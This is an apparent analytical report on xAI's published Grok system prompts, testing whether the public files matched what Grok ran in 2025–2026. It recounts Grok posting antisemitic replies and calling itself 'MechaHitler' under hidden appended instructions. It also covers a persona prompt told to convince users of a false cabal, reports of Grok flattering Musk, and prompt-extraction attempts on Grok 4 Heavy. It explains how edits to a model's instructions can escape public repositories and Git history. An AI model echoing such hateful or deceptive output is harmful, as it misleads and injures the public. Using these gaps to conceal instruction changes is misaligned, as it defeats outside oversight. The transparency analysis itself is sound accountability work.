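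DeepSearch's prompt gives nearly the opposite instruction. It allows absolute statements only when Grok is certain and the subject is not at all sensitive. Otherwise, Grok should use phrases such as "research suggests". Even with both prompts working as xAI had approved them, someone asking about the same controversy could therefore have got a cautious survey from DeepSearch and a skeptical paragraph from the reply bot.

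In the warning about Grok 3.5, xAI also tells Grok not to trust "any X or web sources" that contradict it. This closely resembles the sentence that xAI disowned in February, which told Grok to ignore sources on one subject. The warning is reasonable, because xAI plainly knows better than a stranger on X whether it has released a product, whereas the February sentence protected two powerful men from an unwelcome answer. But since xAI's approved prompts contained instructions to disregard sources, a reviewer could not have rejected the February sentence just for being that type of instruction, and would have had to object to its subject.

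xAI also relaxed its rule on secrecy after February. The earlier prompt barred Grok from ever displaying its instructions, but the chat assistant's file in May let it mention them if the user explicitly asked. This fits better with xAI's statement that its prompts are open.

The four files contain no list of requests that Grok should refuse, although operators often put such rules in a system prompt. xAI may have handled refusals through training or in text it didn't publish. There can be good reasons to withhold some text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* mentions the risk that users will study safety rules to get around them. If xAI withheld rules for that reason, it could have said so in the repository without revealing them.

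### Was xAI the first?

Anthropic made system prompts public before xAI did, so Neowin (2025) was wrong to report that xAI's release was the first by a frontier AI company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, records that Anthropic shared the full system prompt of Claude 3 in March 2024 and has published the prompts of its Claude apps since August of that year. The Verge named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major companies it had checked that published their system prompts. The institute found no published system prompts for the services of the other five companies, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

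xAI was therefore early, though about nine months behind Anthropic's regular publication. It did release something for which Anthropic had no equivalent, the prompt of a bot that answers strangers in public on a social network. *Who Controls the Conversation?* describes disclosure in this industry as voluntary and partial, and sometimes a response to public pressure. All of this applies to xAI, which opened its repository the day after the South Africa replies.

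### What xAI left out

The most obvious omission from the repository is the prompt as it stood on May 14. xAI could have uploaded the altered prompt as one commit and the restored prompt as the next, and GitHub would have shown exactly which words the company had removed.

Each of the four files also came in a single version, with no earlier ones. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called awongh asked how often someone had changed the prompt more subtly without anyone noticing. In frontpage's copy of the thread, one person guessed "probably all the time" and another described the February edit, which users had noticed. Dated earlier versions might have allowed a firmer answer, and would have let people look for the February sentence and see how long it had been there.

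The files for the reply bot and DeepSearch cover only the last step of a longer process. The release omitted the instructions for the earlier steps, in which Grok decides what to search for and what to keep. If Fraser was right that someone had edited the program that prepares the reply bot's analysis, even a full history of these four files would not have contained the altered text.

The files also don't include the names of the people who wrote or approved them. Each commit has an author, but that may only be the person who copied the text to GitHub, since Willison found that employees were still doing this by hand in July. xAI had just said that someone got around its review process, so naming who approved each file, even by job title, would have been a modest way to show that the process now worked.

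Finally, nothing connected the files to the live service. The published snapshot revealed the instruction to be extremely skeptical, which xAI could then be asked to defend, but a snapshot can't show what the service will run tomorrow. The Hacker News commenter phillipcarter went too far in calling a snapshot from a single moment uninteresting and arguing that publishing prompts means nothing unless the repository is "the source of truth for where changes come from". Another commenter, troupo, already doubted that xAI would keep publishing updates, and pointed to the recommendation algorithm that Musk's social network had put on GitHub, which troupo said nobody had updated for two years.

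## Did the published prompts match what Grok was running?

The first serious test of the grok-prompts repository came in July 2025, less than eight weeks after xAI opened it. For about 16 hours, the reply bot ran with extra instructions that were missing from its published prompt, and readers of the repository blamed a published line for the bot's behavior. Other discrepancies emerged that summer. From late 2025, the published and running prompts are hard to compare because xAI added nothing to the repository for about six months.

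### The line that readers could see

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". eWeek reported that xAI updated the system prompts several times between that Sunday and the following Tuesday. One new line told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". According to Czopek, The Verge reported both lines.

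So far the repository was working as xAI had advertised. Anyone could read the prompt without having to extract it from Grok, and compare it with the May version to see how it had changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, attributed the shift to the new instructions, which he considered more aggressive than the old ones.

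That article appeared at 10:53 AM Eastern time on July 8. xAI later said the reply bot had already been receiving a second set of instructions for almost nine hours. Hansen could not have found those instructions on GitHub.

Grok posted the replies that made the news that same day. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed by flooding at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok remarked that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the bot's replies that afternoon.

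On July 10, Willison wrote in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that his "best guess" was that the two new lines in the repository were the root of the problem. Czopek's article of the same day opened with the instruction about politically incorrect claims and said that the antisemitic comments came afterward. eWeek noted that xAI had meanwhile deleted that instruction but kept the one about biased media. The deletion made the instruction look like the cause, but a company acting in a hurry would remove anything that might be responsible.

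The programmer Ian Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame the episode on a prompt. He argued that changing a sentence or two can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the new wording had triggered the behavior, xAI must have taken a looser approach to the safety of the underlying model. Willison added this objection to his post.

### The lines that readers could not see

Late on Friday, July 11, xAI apologized on Grok's X account and gave a technical explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the statement, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reprints it at length. xAI traced the trouble to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, the update caused this software to append a set of "deprecated"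 instructions, which were out of date but had not been removed. They stayed in place until xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM the next day.

xAI printed the appended text, which came to eleven lines. Most were dull. They told Grok to leave out links, to answer in the language of the post and to make no promises to users about their accounts. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran what engineers call ablations. They take out one part of a system at a time, run it again and see whether the fault disappears. xAI blamed three lines:

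1. Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.
3. It should "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI's explanation was that these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its other values. In a thread full of hate speech, it took on the tone of the thread.

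On July 12, Willison compared the first of the three with xAI's repository and found that the sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He then corrected his July 10 post. His original conclusion was reasonable and based on a careful reading of the public record, but on xAI's account it was wrong. Without a published prompt, he would have had less evidence, but he might also have been slower to settle on a cause. An incomplete record can mislead people because they look for the cause among the lines they can see.

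One of the eleven appended lines was the "extremely skeptical" instruction from the reply bot's May template, so the leftover instructions were probably related to that template, perhaps as an earlier draft. If they were once in regular use, as "deprecated" suggests, then xAI had at some point deliberately told its bot not to worry about offending people. xAI didn't say whether it did so before the repository existed or later, without recording it there.

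### How far to believe xAI's account

The July report was a great improvement on the May statement. xAI gave the added wording, said when the change started and ended, and described how it had looked for the cause. In May it had given only the start time. Outsiders could now use the wording to at least try to reproduce the behavior.

Some independent evidence also supports the explanation. The published lines had been out since July 7 or earlier, but the worst replies came on July 8, after the hidden instructions were added. The lines xAI blamed are consistent with what Grok wrote. In the exchange about Hitler, a user asked a leading question in an ugly thread, and Grok went along enthusiastically. Musk had given a similar explanation on July 9, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". xAI added that no other service using its models was affected, which would be hard to explain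 if the model alone were at fault.

Other details fit less well. Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting. On July 12, hours after the report had described the cause as independent of the underlying model, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix things with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post. Both statements can be partly true. The leftover lines may have set off an outburst that a better-trained model would not have produced. Bicking had said something similar.

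The ablations also prove less than xAI's summary implies. The model presumably received the published prompt and the appended lines together. If xAI removed the appended lines one by one and left the published text in place, it could learn that those lines were needed for the effect, but not whether the published instruction about politically incorrect claims had contributed. xAI didn't release the experiments, and their result was convenient for the company because it attributed the problem to old code that nobody had meant to run, rather than to wording the company had approved.

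The report's quotations are inconsistent. In the full list, the first line xAI blames begins "You tell like it is", but a few paragraphs later it begins "You tell it like it is". xAI also refers to an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that isn't in the list. Small differences in wording can change a model's answers, so anyone repeating the test would want the original file.

Grok was very likely running the hidden lines, since xAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. It is much less certain that those lines were the whole cause.

 

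xAI also wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. It disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, so Grok went on posting for at least three hours after its makers knew that something was wrong. The report ended with a list of repairs. xAI had deleted the appended instructions, replayed the threads that had set Grok off and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub.

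### Grok 4 and its missing opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, in the middle of all this, and users soon noticed something odd about it. Asked for a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes the same habit with abortion, the First Amendment and immigration. Asked about the best type of mango, Grok 4 left Musk out of it.

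The published prompt for Grok 4 contained no instruction to consult Musk, and there is no sign that a hidden prompt did. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, readers could not have learned about this behavior from the published prompt, even if it matched the deployed one word for word.

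A second fault was that Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the previous week's events.

On July 15, xAI announced that it had changed the prompts to deal with both faults and had put the details on GitHub. Besides the instruction about independent analysis, it added a line in another file saying that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity or preferences. Like the February sentence about Musk and Trump, this line told Grok to disregard sources, but here anyone could read it and judge whether the reason was good. xAI later added the words "even when asked", and Willison could report that too. This episode comes closest to what the company had promised in May, although xAI announced the edits only after making them.

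Reporters disagreed about what the new files contained. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quoted the same permission as part of xAI's instructions to Grok 4. Both may be right, since the repository held several files and xAI was changing them from day to day. Neither passage identifies the file or the commit, and a reader would need both to settle the matter.

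### Did Grok 4 Heavy hide its prompt?

A few days before those commits, a report spread that xAI had gone back to keeping its prompts secret. It concerned Grok 4 Heavy, a version that spends longer on each question and was then available only to people paying $300 a month. When an anonymous subscriber asked Heavy for its system prompt, it replied that it was unable to show it. The subscriber then asked whether the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answered yes. Sometimes it began to print the prompt and then stopped.

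Willison, who heard the story from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, compared it with a February post that Babuschkin had since deleted. Babuschkin had written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", and explained that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

Willison then corrected the story twice. He first wrote that the cause might be a display fault, because Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags, labels in angle brackets that a web page may treat as formatting and fail to show. When another user told Heavy to write the tags with underscores instead, it printed what looked like the opening of a prompt. In his second correction, Willison noted that Heavy can search the web, so it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt there and repeated that rather than its own. He concluded that it was impossible to tell.

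Heavy's "yes" adds little, because the question was leading and the model may not have known the answer. The accusation against xAI is therefore unproven. But the second correction raises a problem for everyone else, because a chatbot with a search tool can repeat a company's published prompt when someone asks for the private one. The two will then seem to match even if they differ.

### The personas

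In August 2025, 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing prompts that xAI had not announced. These were instructions for Grok's characters, including a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt called the character "a crazy conspiracist" with an "ELEVATED and WILD voice". The character was supposed to spend its time on the message board 4chan and convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

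xAI doesn't mention characters in its description of grok-prompts, and the contents that SourcePulse lists include no personas. On that description, nothing was missing. But in May the company had promised to publish its Grok system prompts without making an exception for characters, and these were Grok system prompts by any ordinary reading.

A person who picks a character called a conspiracist presumably expects some nonsense, and publishing the prompt might spoil the fiction. That reason for withholding prompts is weaker for a therapist or a doctor, whose users may take the advice seriously. Oddly, xAI told the bot under public scrutiny to be truth-seeking while telling another of its products to persuade people of a falsehood, and readers of the repository had no way to notice the contrast.

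### What the repository was good for

The wording xAI approved probably affected more answers than the hidden edits that made the headlines. The lines appended in July were in use for 16 hours. The instruction to assume that the media are biased, which xAI's reviewers had approved, stayed in use after those lines were removed.

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times analysis of Grok's political answers, Grok claimed after the July 6 change that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt's influence was limited. A comparison like this depends on knowing what the instructions were and when they changed. For most chatbots, outsiders would have had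 to piece that together from leaks.

Publishing the prompts also made xAI answerable for their wording, a benefit that does not depend on the repository ever exposing tampering. GitHub users posted objections to the July changes, Hansen could explain to a business magazine why the answers had shifted, and fact-checkers could quote the instruction. None of them had to argue first about whether the text was genuine, as people did with Tufekci's screenshot in May.

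In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompt used "across its Grok product suite". xAI deserved some credit, because most of its rivals published nothing comparable. But the published text was not complete, since it had left out the personas and the lines appended in July, and xAI would soon stop releasing updates regularly.

### The commits stop

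In late October 2025, the repository's GitHub page still listed September 2 as the date of its latest update. Willison was trying out a new model, Grok 4 Fast, on September 20. Unless xAI had uploaded that model's prompt more than two weeks early, the model launched without a published prompt.

At least one more commit followed. A SourcePulse profile from May 2026 lists the last commit as "6 months ago", or about November 2025, although its summary describes the repository as "actively updated". GitHub users continued to bookmark the repository, and the total rose from 3,566 in October 2025 to 4,135 in May 2026.

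xAI also released Grok 4.1 in November, so the last commit may have been the new model's prompt. From November 1 to 14, xAI gave early versions of the model to a growing share of users on grok.com, X and its phone apps without telling them, in what it called a "silent rollout". During that time, two people could have read the same published prompt, asked Grok the same question and received answers from different models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported safety evaluations run with "our production system prompt", so anyone who wants to repeat them needs the text of that prompt.

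More models followed. *How to use*, a guide to a third-party collection of system prompts, lists Grok 4.2 among the collection's contents. The software company ClickUp includes a beta of Grok 4.3 in its list of xAI's releases. *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026* (2026), a page by another vendor, AI Toolbox, dates Grok 4.6 to August 12, 2026. xAI published no new prompt for any model it released between the last commit and May 2026. SourcePulse's profile is too old to show whether xAI published one for Grok 4.6.

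The published prompts are probably missing later changes, although xAI could have kept using its November wording with each new model. The company had revised its prompts several times in three days the previous July, and new models tend to bring new tools and features that a prompt has to describe. xAI doesn't appear to have explained the pause in publication. People who want the later prompts have had to rely on collections of extracted text, whose accuracy is uncertain, or on whatever is disclosed in court.

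Willison, who had followed the repository closely in 2025, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products. He may have forgotten about xAI, but more likely he no longer counted its repository because it had become inactive.

xAI did publish one more prompt, as part of the code for its programming tool, Grok Build. As Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts, users had found that the tool could upload the entire folder it was running in to xAI's servers. One reported losing control of passwords, private keys and family photographs in this way. xAI disabled the feature and released the code within hours. The timing recalls the opening of grok-prompts in May 2025. Both times, xAI published under pressure, and in the case of grok-prompts the updates dwindled once the pressure had passed.

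xAI's newest product, Grok Bot, is an agent launched in August 2026 that carries out tasks on its own computer. In October, Musk said that it would also use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he did not say which model would handle which tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A published prompt for Grok Bot would therefore not show which company's model was using it.

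| Episode | Did xAI publish the relevant text? | Who found the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: sentence about Musk and Trump | No; the repository did not exist yet | Users, by asking Grok |
| May 2025: South Africa edit | Never | Users, from the replies |
| July 2025: "politically incorrect" line | Yes, at about the time of the change | Reporters and other readers of the repository |
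| July 7–8, 2025: appended instructions | Afterward, in a post on X on July 11 | Users saw the replies; xAI says it noticed that morning |
| July 2025: Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | No such instruction is known; xAI published the fix around July 15 | Users, from the search logs |
| July 2025: Grok 4 Heavy | Unclear, as is whether it hid anything | An anonymous subscriber |
| August 2025: persona prompts | Apparently not in the repository; Grok's website exposed them | Outsiders, as 404 Media reported |
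| About November 2025 to May 2026: prompts for new models | No new commits | Outsiders, from the repository's dates |

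## Which kinds of tampering would a public prompt repository reveal?

In 2025, readers of grok-prompts were the first to notice only one of the disputed changes to Grok's instructions, the July line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had approved and uploaded. The changes that xAI disowned were all discovered in other ways, partly because the repository did not exist until after the May edit. But it probably would not have revealed that edit anyway, for reasons that apply to any company that publishes its prompts.

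### Five conditions

A public repository exposes a change to a chatbot's instructions only if:

1. the published prompt is complete;
2. it is current;
3. it is the text that the live service loads;
4. nobody can quietly rewrite the repository's history;
5. somebody reads it.

Publishing a complete prompt is difficult because a deployed prompt usually comes from several files and programs. A tamperer who knows that one file is public can put the new sentence in another. The company could leave out the parts that contain users' names or messages. It would be enough to publish all the wording it controls and say where the rest comes from.

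Some prompt wording may be dangerous to publish. *Make The Prompt Public* (2025), an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a list of secret bomb-making techniques that a chatbot must not mention. The group would let a company black out such a passage if it explained why and gave the public a reason to trust the explanation, such as approval from outside experts. Without such a check, the blacked-out passage would be the obvious place to hide an edit.

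A late copy can miss a short edit. Suppose a company copies its live prompt to GitHub once a week, and someone alters the live text for 16 hours, about as long as the leftover instructions ran in July. If the edit starts at a random time, the chance that the weekly copy captures it is 16/168, or a little under one in ten. With monthly copying, the chance is about one in 45.

Even if the public copy is complete and current, the service may load its prompt from a different file. Careful staff can keep the two texts the same for months, but they will differ as soon as someone edits the live prompt without updating the public one. And anyone who can rewrite the repository's history can make an edit, leave it in place long enough to affect the service's answers, and then erase the record of it.

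Finally, a public repository helps only if someone reads the commits. People noticed Grok's changes quickly in July 2025. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) dated the new lines to 7:01 PM Eastern on a Sunday, and by Tuesday morning Quiroz-Gutierrez was reporting users' complaints about them. Few companies' prompts attract that much attention. Readers also have to recognize a bad line, which can be hard in files that already tell Grok to distrust certain sources.

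### Loading and copying

There are two basic ways to connect a public repository to a chatbot:

```
Loading:  edit → public repository → live service
Copying:  edit → live service → (later, by hand) public repository
```

In the loading design, the service takes its prompt from the repository, so new wording has no effect until someone commits it in public. Removing the wording would create another commit, and readers could see both. To avoid publishing the change, a tamperer would have to alter the software that fetches the prompt, which is more work than editing the prompt.

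In the copying design, staff change the live prompt and update the repository afterwards. A tamperer can hide a change by not copying it to the repository. They don't have to forge or erase any records, because the repository never contained the change. Anyone who checks GitHub will find the old wording and no sign of tampering.

xAI used the copying design. In the Hacker News thread *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt* (2025), Jeremy Howard wrote that the repository "isn't synced with what's in prod", meaning the live service.

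The copying design can still expose tampering by accident. If the employee who updates GitHub copies the text from the live service, they will publish an altered sentence along with the rest. This is a real risk for a discreet edit that stays in place for weeks. But if the employee copies from an internal file of approved wording, the published text won't include the edit.

Willison proposed an intermediate option, a repository that updates automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Updates would then not be forgotten or delayed. The repository would also reveal a change that an employee made through the normal deployment tools without asking anyone. It would not reveal wording that entered the service by another route, because it would copy only what went through the deployment system.

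One commenter in the Hacker News thread thought xAI would never automate the updates because it was "too risky". Some of the reasons for caution are sound. If a service loads its prompt straight from GitHub, a stolen GitHub password or a carelessly merged pull request can change what millions of people read. A company could reduce both risks by having the service accept only commits that a second person has approved, but this would slow emergency changes somewhat. The company would also have to publish any defense against a new trick as soon as it began using it.

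### What each kind of change leaves behind

| Kind of change | Loading design | Copying design |
|---|---|---|
| An edit recorded in the repository | Visible at once | Visible, perhaps late |
| An edit made only in the live service | Needs a change to the loading software | Invisible unless someone copies it |
| Text added by other software | Invisible | Invisible |
| A new setting for a published condition | Condition visible, setting invisible | Condition visible at best, setting invisible |
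| A change to the model | Invisible | Invisible |

The loading design is a clear improvement for only one of these five kinds of change, though that is the kind people usually mean when they talk about a rogue employee. It does not reveal the last three.

In July, xAI described a case of text being added by other software. The May incident may have been another, if Colin Fraser was right that someone had edited the program that prepares the reply bot's notes. AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if the South Africa instruction came in through a peripheral tool, prompt transparency "would be a red herring". That goes a little too far, because a company could publish the tool's instructions as well, but it would have to do so for every tool that can add text to the model's input.

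Conditional instructions pose a different problem because anyone can read them, but only xAI knows when the settings they depend on change. For example, the chat assistant's template, quoted in the same essay, has a line telling Grok that it can search the web, which Grok receives only if a setting called "disable_search" is off. If an employee turned the setting on for an afternoon, Grok would answer questions about that day's news without searching the web, and the published file would not change.

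A blank that the software fills in can conceal more than a switch. If a template contained the line "Ignore all sources on this list" followed by a blank, the February sentence about Musk and Trump could sit in that list for months without appearing in the repository. Readers would know that xAI kept a list and could demand to see it, but they couldn't tell when a name was added.

### The answers that softened in April

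AI Futures Project argues that the prompt is the easiest place to interfere with a chatbot, because training takes weeks or months and is poorly suited to "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO". A patient company could still use training to push opinions more subtly than any of the 2025 edits did, and a rule requiring it to publish its prompts would not reveal this.

The Decoder may have seen a change of this sort in its April 2025 tests, when Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Their responses also suggested that the label "misinformation" is often applied to opinions that depart from a "mainstream narrative".

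Other answers had a similar tone. Grok said that the threat level of climate change "depends on perspective". When asked about American democracy, it said that Trump "pushes boundaries", but that "destroy" would imply a more imminent collapse. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave firmer answers with more evidence. But Grok did not reliably defend the president. When asked whether Trump was amplifying Russian propaganda, Grok 3 replied that his rhetoric "risks legitimizing disinformation".

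The Decoder concluded from the consistency of Grok's main answer that someone had changed its behavior on purpose. Since xAI said the prompt had not changed, The Decoder suspected retraining or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. He thereby acknowledged that the prompt is only one of several, but he did not admit that xAI had used the others or promise to disclose them.

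The tests are suggestive, but they don't establish the cause. The Decoder did not report how many times it asked each question, and Grok's answers vary. Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave the same evasive answer. Retraining both models to handle one question seems like more work than adding a single filter or changing what the search tool returned, either of which could affect both. By April there were also many articles about the controversy on the web, and Grok's answers may have drawn on them.

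Whatever the cause, a repository would not have revealed it. If grok-prompts had existed in April and met all five conditions, readers could have confirmed that the prompt was unchanged, as xAI said, and some would have concluded that nothing had happened.

The repository also didn't clearly explain why the reply bot began to praise Musk extravagantly in November 2025. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reported that xAI had updated the repository three days earlier. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs, but nothing that clearly accounted for the flattery, so the repository only made the published prompt a less likely cause. Grok's private chatbot behaved more normally and said that the basketball player LeBron James was in better shape than Musk. This suggests that the cause was specific to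 the reply bot, such as unpublished text or a different version of the model.

AI Futures Project proposes that companies also publish their model specs, which set out the values and behavior they are training for. Outsiders could then judge a model against its spec, but they could not tell from the spec whether the company had followed it in training.

### What Git's history proves

GitHub stores its repositories with Git, a program for recording changes to files. Git gives every commit a hash, a string of characters that it calculates from the commit's contents. If anyone changes so much as a comma, the calculation gives a completely different string. The hash of the previous commit goes into the calculation too:

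hash of commit *n* = H(files, author, date, message, hash of commit *n* − 1)

Git computes each commit's hash with a fixed mathematical procedure that anyone can repeat. Suppose a repository has commits A, B and C, and the owner removes an embarrassing sentence from B. This gives B a new hash. C's hash depends on B's, so C and every later commit get new hashes too. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) call this a "snowball effect" in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*. Anyone who recorded C's old hash can tell that something earlier has changed, and can see what changed if they also kept the old files.

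Someone who arrives after a rewrite sees only a tidy history with valid hashes. To study rewriting, Rapaport and colleagues therefore had to rely on Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly copies public repositories. They compared successive copies of 111 million repositories and found rewritten history in 1.22 million, or about 1.1 percent. Much of this was routine cleanup of drafts, but some owners had removed private keys uploaded by mistake, and others had changed a project's license retroactively. The study had to leave out 199 million archived projects that Software Heritage had visited fewer than two times. The archive also misses any edit that appears and disappears between two visits.

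Rewriting the history of grok-prompts would be risky for xAI because many people have copies. In October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed 358 forks, which are copies of the repository under other accounts. Each fork preserves the history up to its owner's last update. In July, Willison found that one of the hidden lines was missing from the published history. In principle, xAI could have published that line and then erased it, but there is no sign that it did, and anyone could check the forks.

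Names and dates are much weaker evidence, because whoever makes a commit can set them freely. A GitHub user named Lin Terry once backdated commits so that they spelled LOVE on a profile page, then asked on Git's mailing list whether this was a bug. Jonathan Nieder answered that it was "an intentional capability". A company could upload a prompt today with last month's date and appear to have published it on time.

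Developers can attach a cryptographic signature to a commit to prove that the holder of a particular key made it. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* that Git has no way of telling outsiders which keys to trust, so xAI would also have to publish a list of its employees' keys. Signing is uncommon even among programmers. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that GitHub could verify only 10 percent of the commits made over five years in 60 open-source repositories. A signature also identifies only the person who made the commit, who in the copying design may be a junior employee pasting in wording that somebody else wrote and a third person ordered.

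Outsiders depend on GitHub's log for the true time of an upload. Yelgundhalli and colleagues warn that a dishonest or hacked hosting site could drop, reorder or alter entries, and that its users could not detect this themselves. This danger is fairly remote for grok-prompts, since xAI doesn't run GitHub and would need its help to tamper with the log. The greater weakness is that hashes, signatures and logs protect only what someone has put into the repository, so they can't reveal an edit made only in the live service.

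### February, May and July against the five conditions

Only the July incident happened after xAI had opened the grok-prompts repository. Judging what the repository would have revealed in February and May requires imagining that xAI had already opened it and was updating it by hand.

A public repository would have had the best chance of revealing the February edit. On Babuschkin's account, the employee thought the sentence about Musk and Trump would help and had no reason to conceal it. If reviewers overlooked it before a larger update, as The Decoder reported, it went through the ordinary process, and a colleague might well have copied it to GitHub with everything else. The main doubt is whether the repository would have included the right file. In a post that Latin Times reproduces, the X user who found the sentence described it as "part of the Grok prompt that returns search results".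 The files that xAI published in May left out most of the search instructions, so the sentence might have been in a file that nobody outside the company could read. If the repository had included that file, it would have been especially valuable in February, because the edit was barely noticeable in Grok's answers.

A published copy of the prompt would almost certainly have missed the May edit. Someone who had just got around xAI's code review was not going to upload the new wording to GitHub, and the edit lasted only hours, too short a time for a routine update to pick it up. The loading design would have revealed the edit if it was made to the main template, because the tamperer would have had to publish the instruction at 3:15 in the morning, and its wording would now be public. If the edit was to the program that prepares Grok's notes, the loading design would have missed it too. Either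 way, Grok's replies revealed the tampering within hours, so the main gain would have been knowing the exact wording.

Even a service that loaded its prompt directly from GitHub would not have revealed the July instructions. According to xAI, software added them to the prompt on its way to the model, so the service could have loaded a current file and still run the extra lines. The repository had many readers, but it was incomplete and did not contain the lines that xAI later blamed. When The Verge reported the newly published lines, it had noted that xAI might have made other changes that were not public.

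To catch the July instructions, xAI would have had to record the full text the model received, after every program had added to it. These records contain users' messages, so xAI could not publish them unedited. But it could remove the messages and automatically compare the rest with the approved wording, which would have flagged eleven unexpected lines on the first request.

### Transparency theater?

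Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda and online manipulation, was about to publish *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (2025), an essay on the South Africa replies, when xAI announced its repository. One of her requests in the essay was for public system prompts "with versioning". She added a note that the repository could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

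One part of the worry is that xAI would stop publishing as soon as it became inconvenient. In July the repository embarrassed xAI, which responded by publishing more. It kept adding to the files until about November, and SourcePulse's May 2026 profile shows no commits after that. DiResta was right that the updates would not last, but there is no evidence that embarrassment ended them.

A repository can also look like openness while the important decisions happen elsewhere. DiResta also wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a trained model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive, and to keep audit trails of the model's outputs. xAI promised neither. The April answers show why she wanted disclosure, and the deleted May replies show why she wanted audit trails. A Hacker News commenter, in a thread that frontpage copied, wrote that nothing proved these were the only prompts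 in use, and that next time the company would point to its "transparency" to explain why manipulation was impossible.

Partial disclosure does risk becoming theater, but it has also let outsiders test how xAI's prompts affect Grok. The New York Times could run Grok with xAI's earlier prompts and compare its answers because it knew what those prompts were. According to The Decoder's summary, the Times also found that on July 15, days after apologizing for the bot's behavior, xAI restored a prompt permitting politically incorrect answers. This change was approved policy, and it probably mattered more to Grok's users than whether an employee had skipped a review.

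A published prompt also makes it possible to prove the company wrong later. Before May 2025, there was no public record from which an instruction could be shown to be missing. Willison was able to show this in July, but he relied on xAI's own decision to print the hidden lines. If xAI had called the episode a glitch and said no more, the repository would still have looked complete. To catch a company that keeps quiet, outsiders need a leak, a witness, a court order or a successful extraction to compare with the published text.

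So DiResta's phrase is too harsh for the summer of 2025, when people were learning a good deal from the files, but about right as a warning to anyone who relies on them to detect tampering. It fits better after the updates stopped, although even an outdated file can expose xAI to criticism. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026) examined safety rules in the repository that xAI had last updated two months before. The rules forbade help with child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when people asked for images of young women. If xAI had tightened the rules since then, it could have answered the criticism by uploading the new ones.

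## Can outsiders check that the published prompt is the one in use?

When Ars Technica criticized the safety rules in grok-prompts in January 2026, its readers could not know whether Grok was still receiving those rules. Outsiders can ask Grok for its instructions or study its answers, which can reveal a mismatch but cannot establish that the published and deployed prompts are the same. To establish that, xAI would have to supply some kind of technical proof.

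### Asking the chatbot

Outsiders can extract a prompt from the model and compare it with the published one. *Just Ask* (2026) did this with Grok 4.1 Fast and the prompt on GitHub. The two scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, so the published file was probably close to what that model was running.

The score can't rule out a short edit, though, because a long prompt with one added sentence about South Africa would still score very high. It also doesn't mean that 89 percent of the words matched. As with Grok 4 Heavy, the model may have been repeating the public file.

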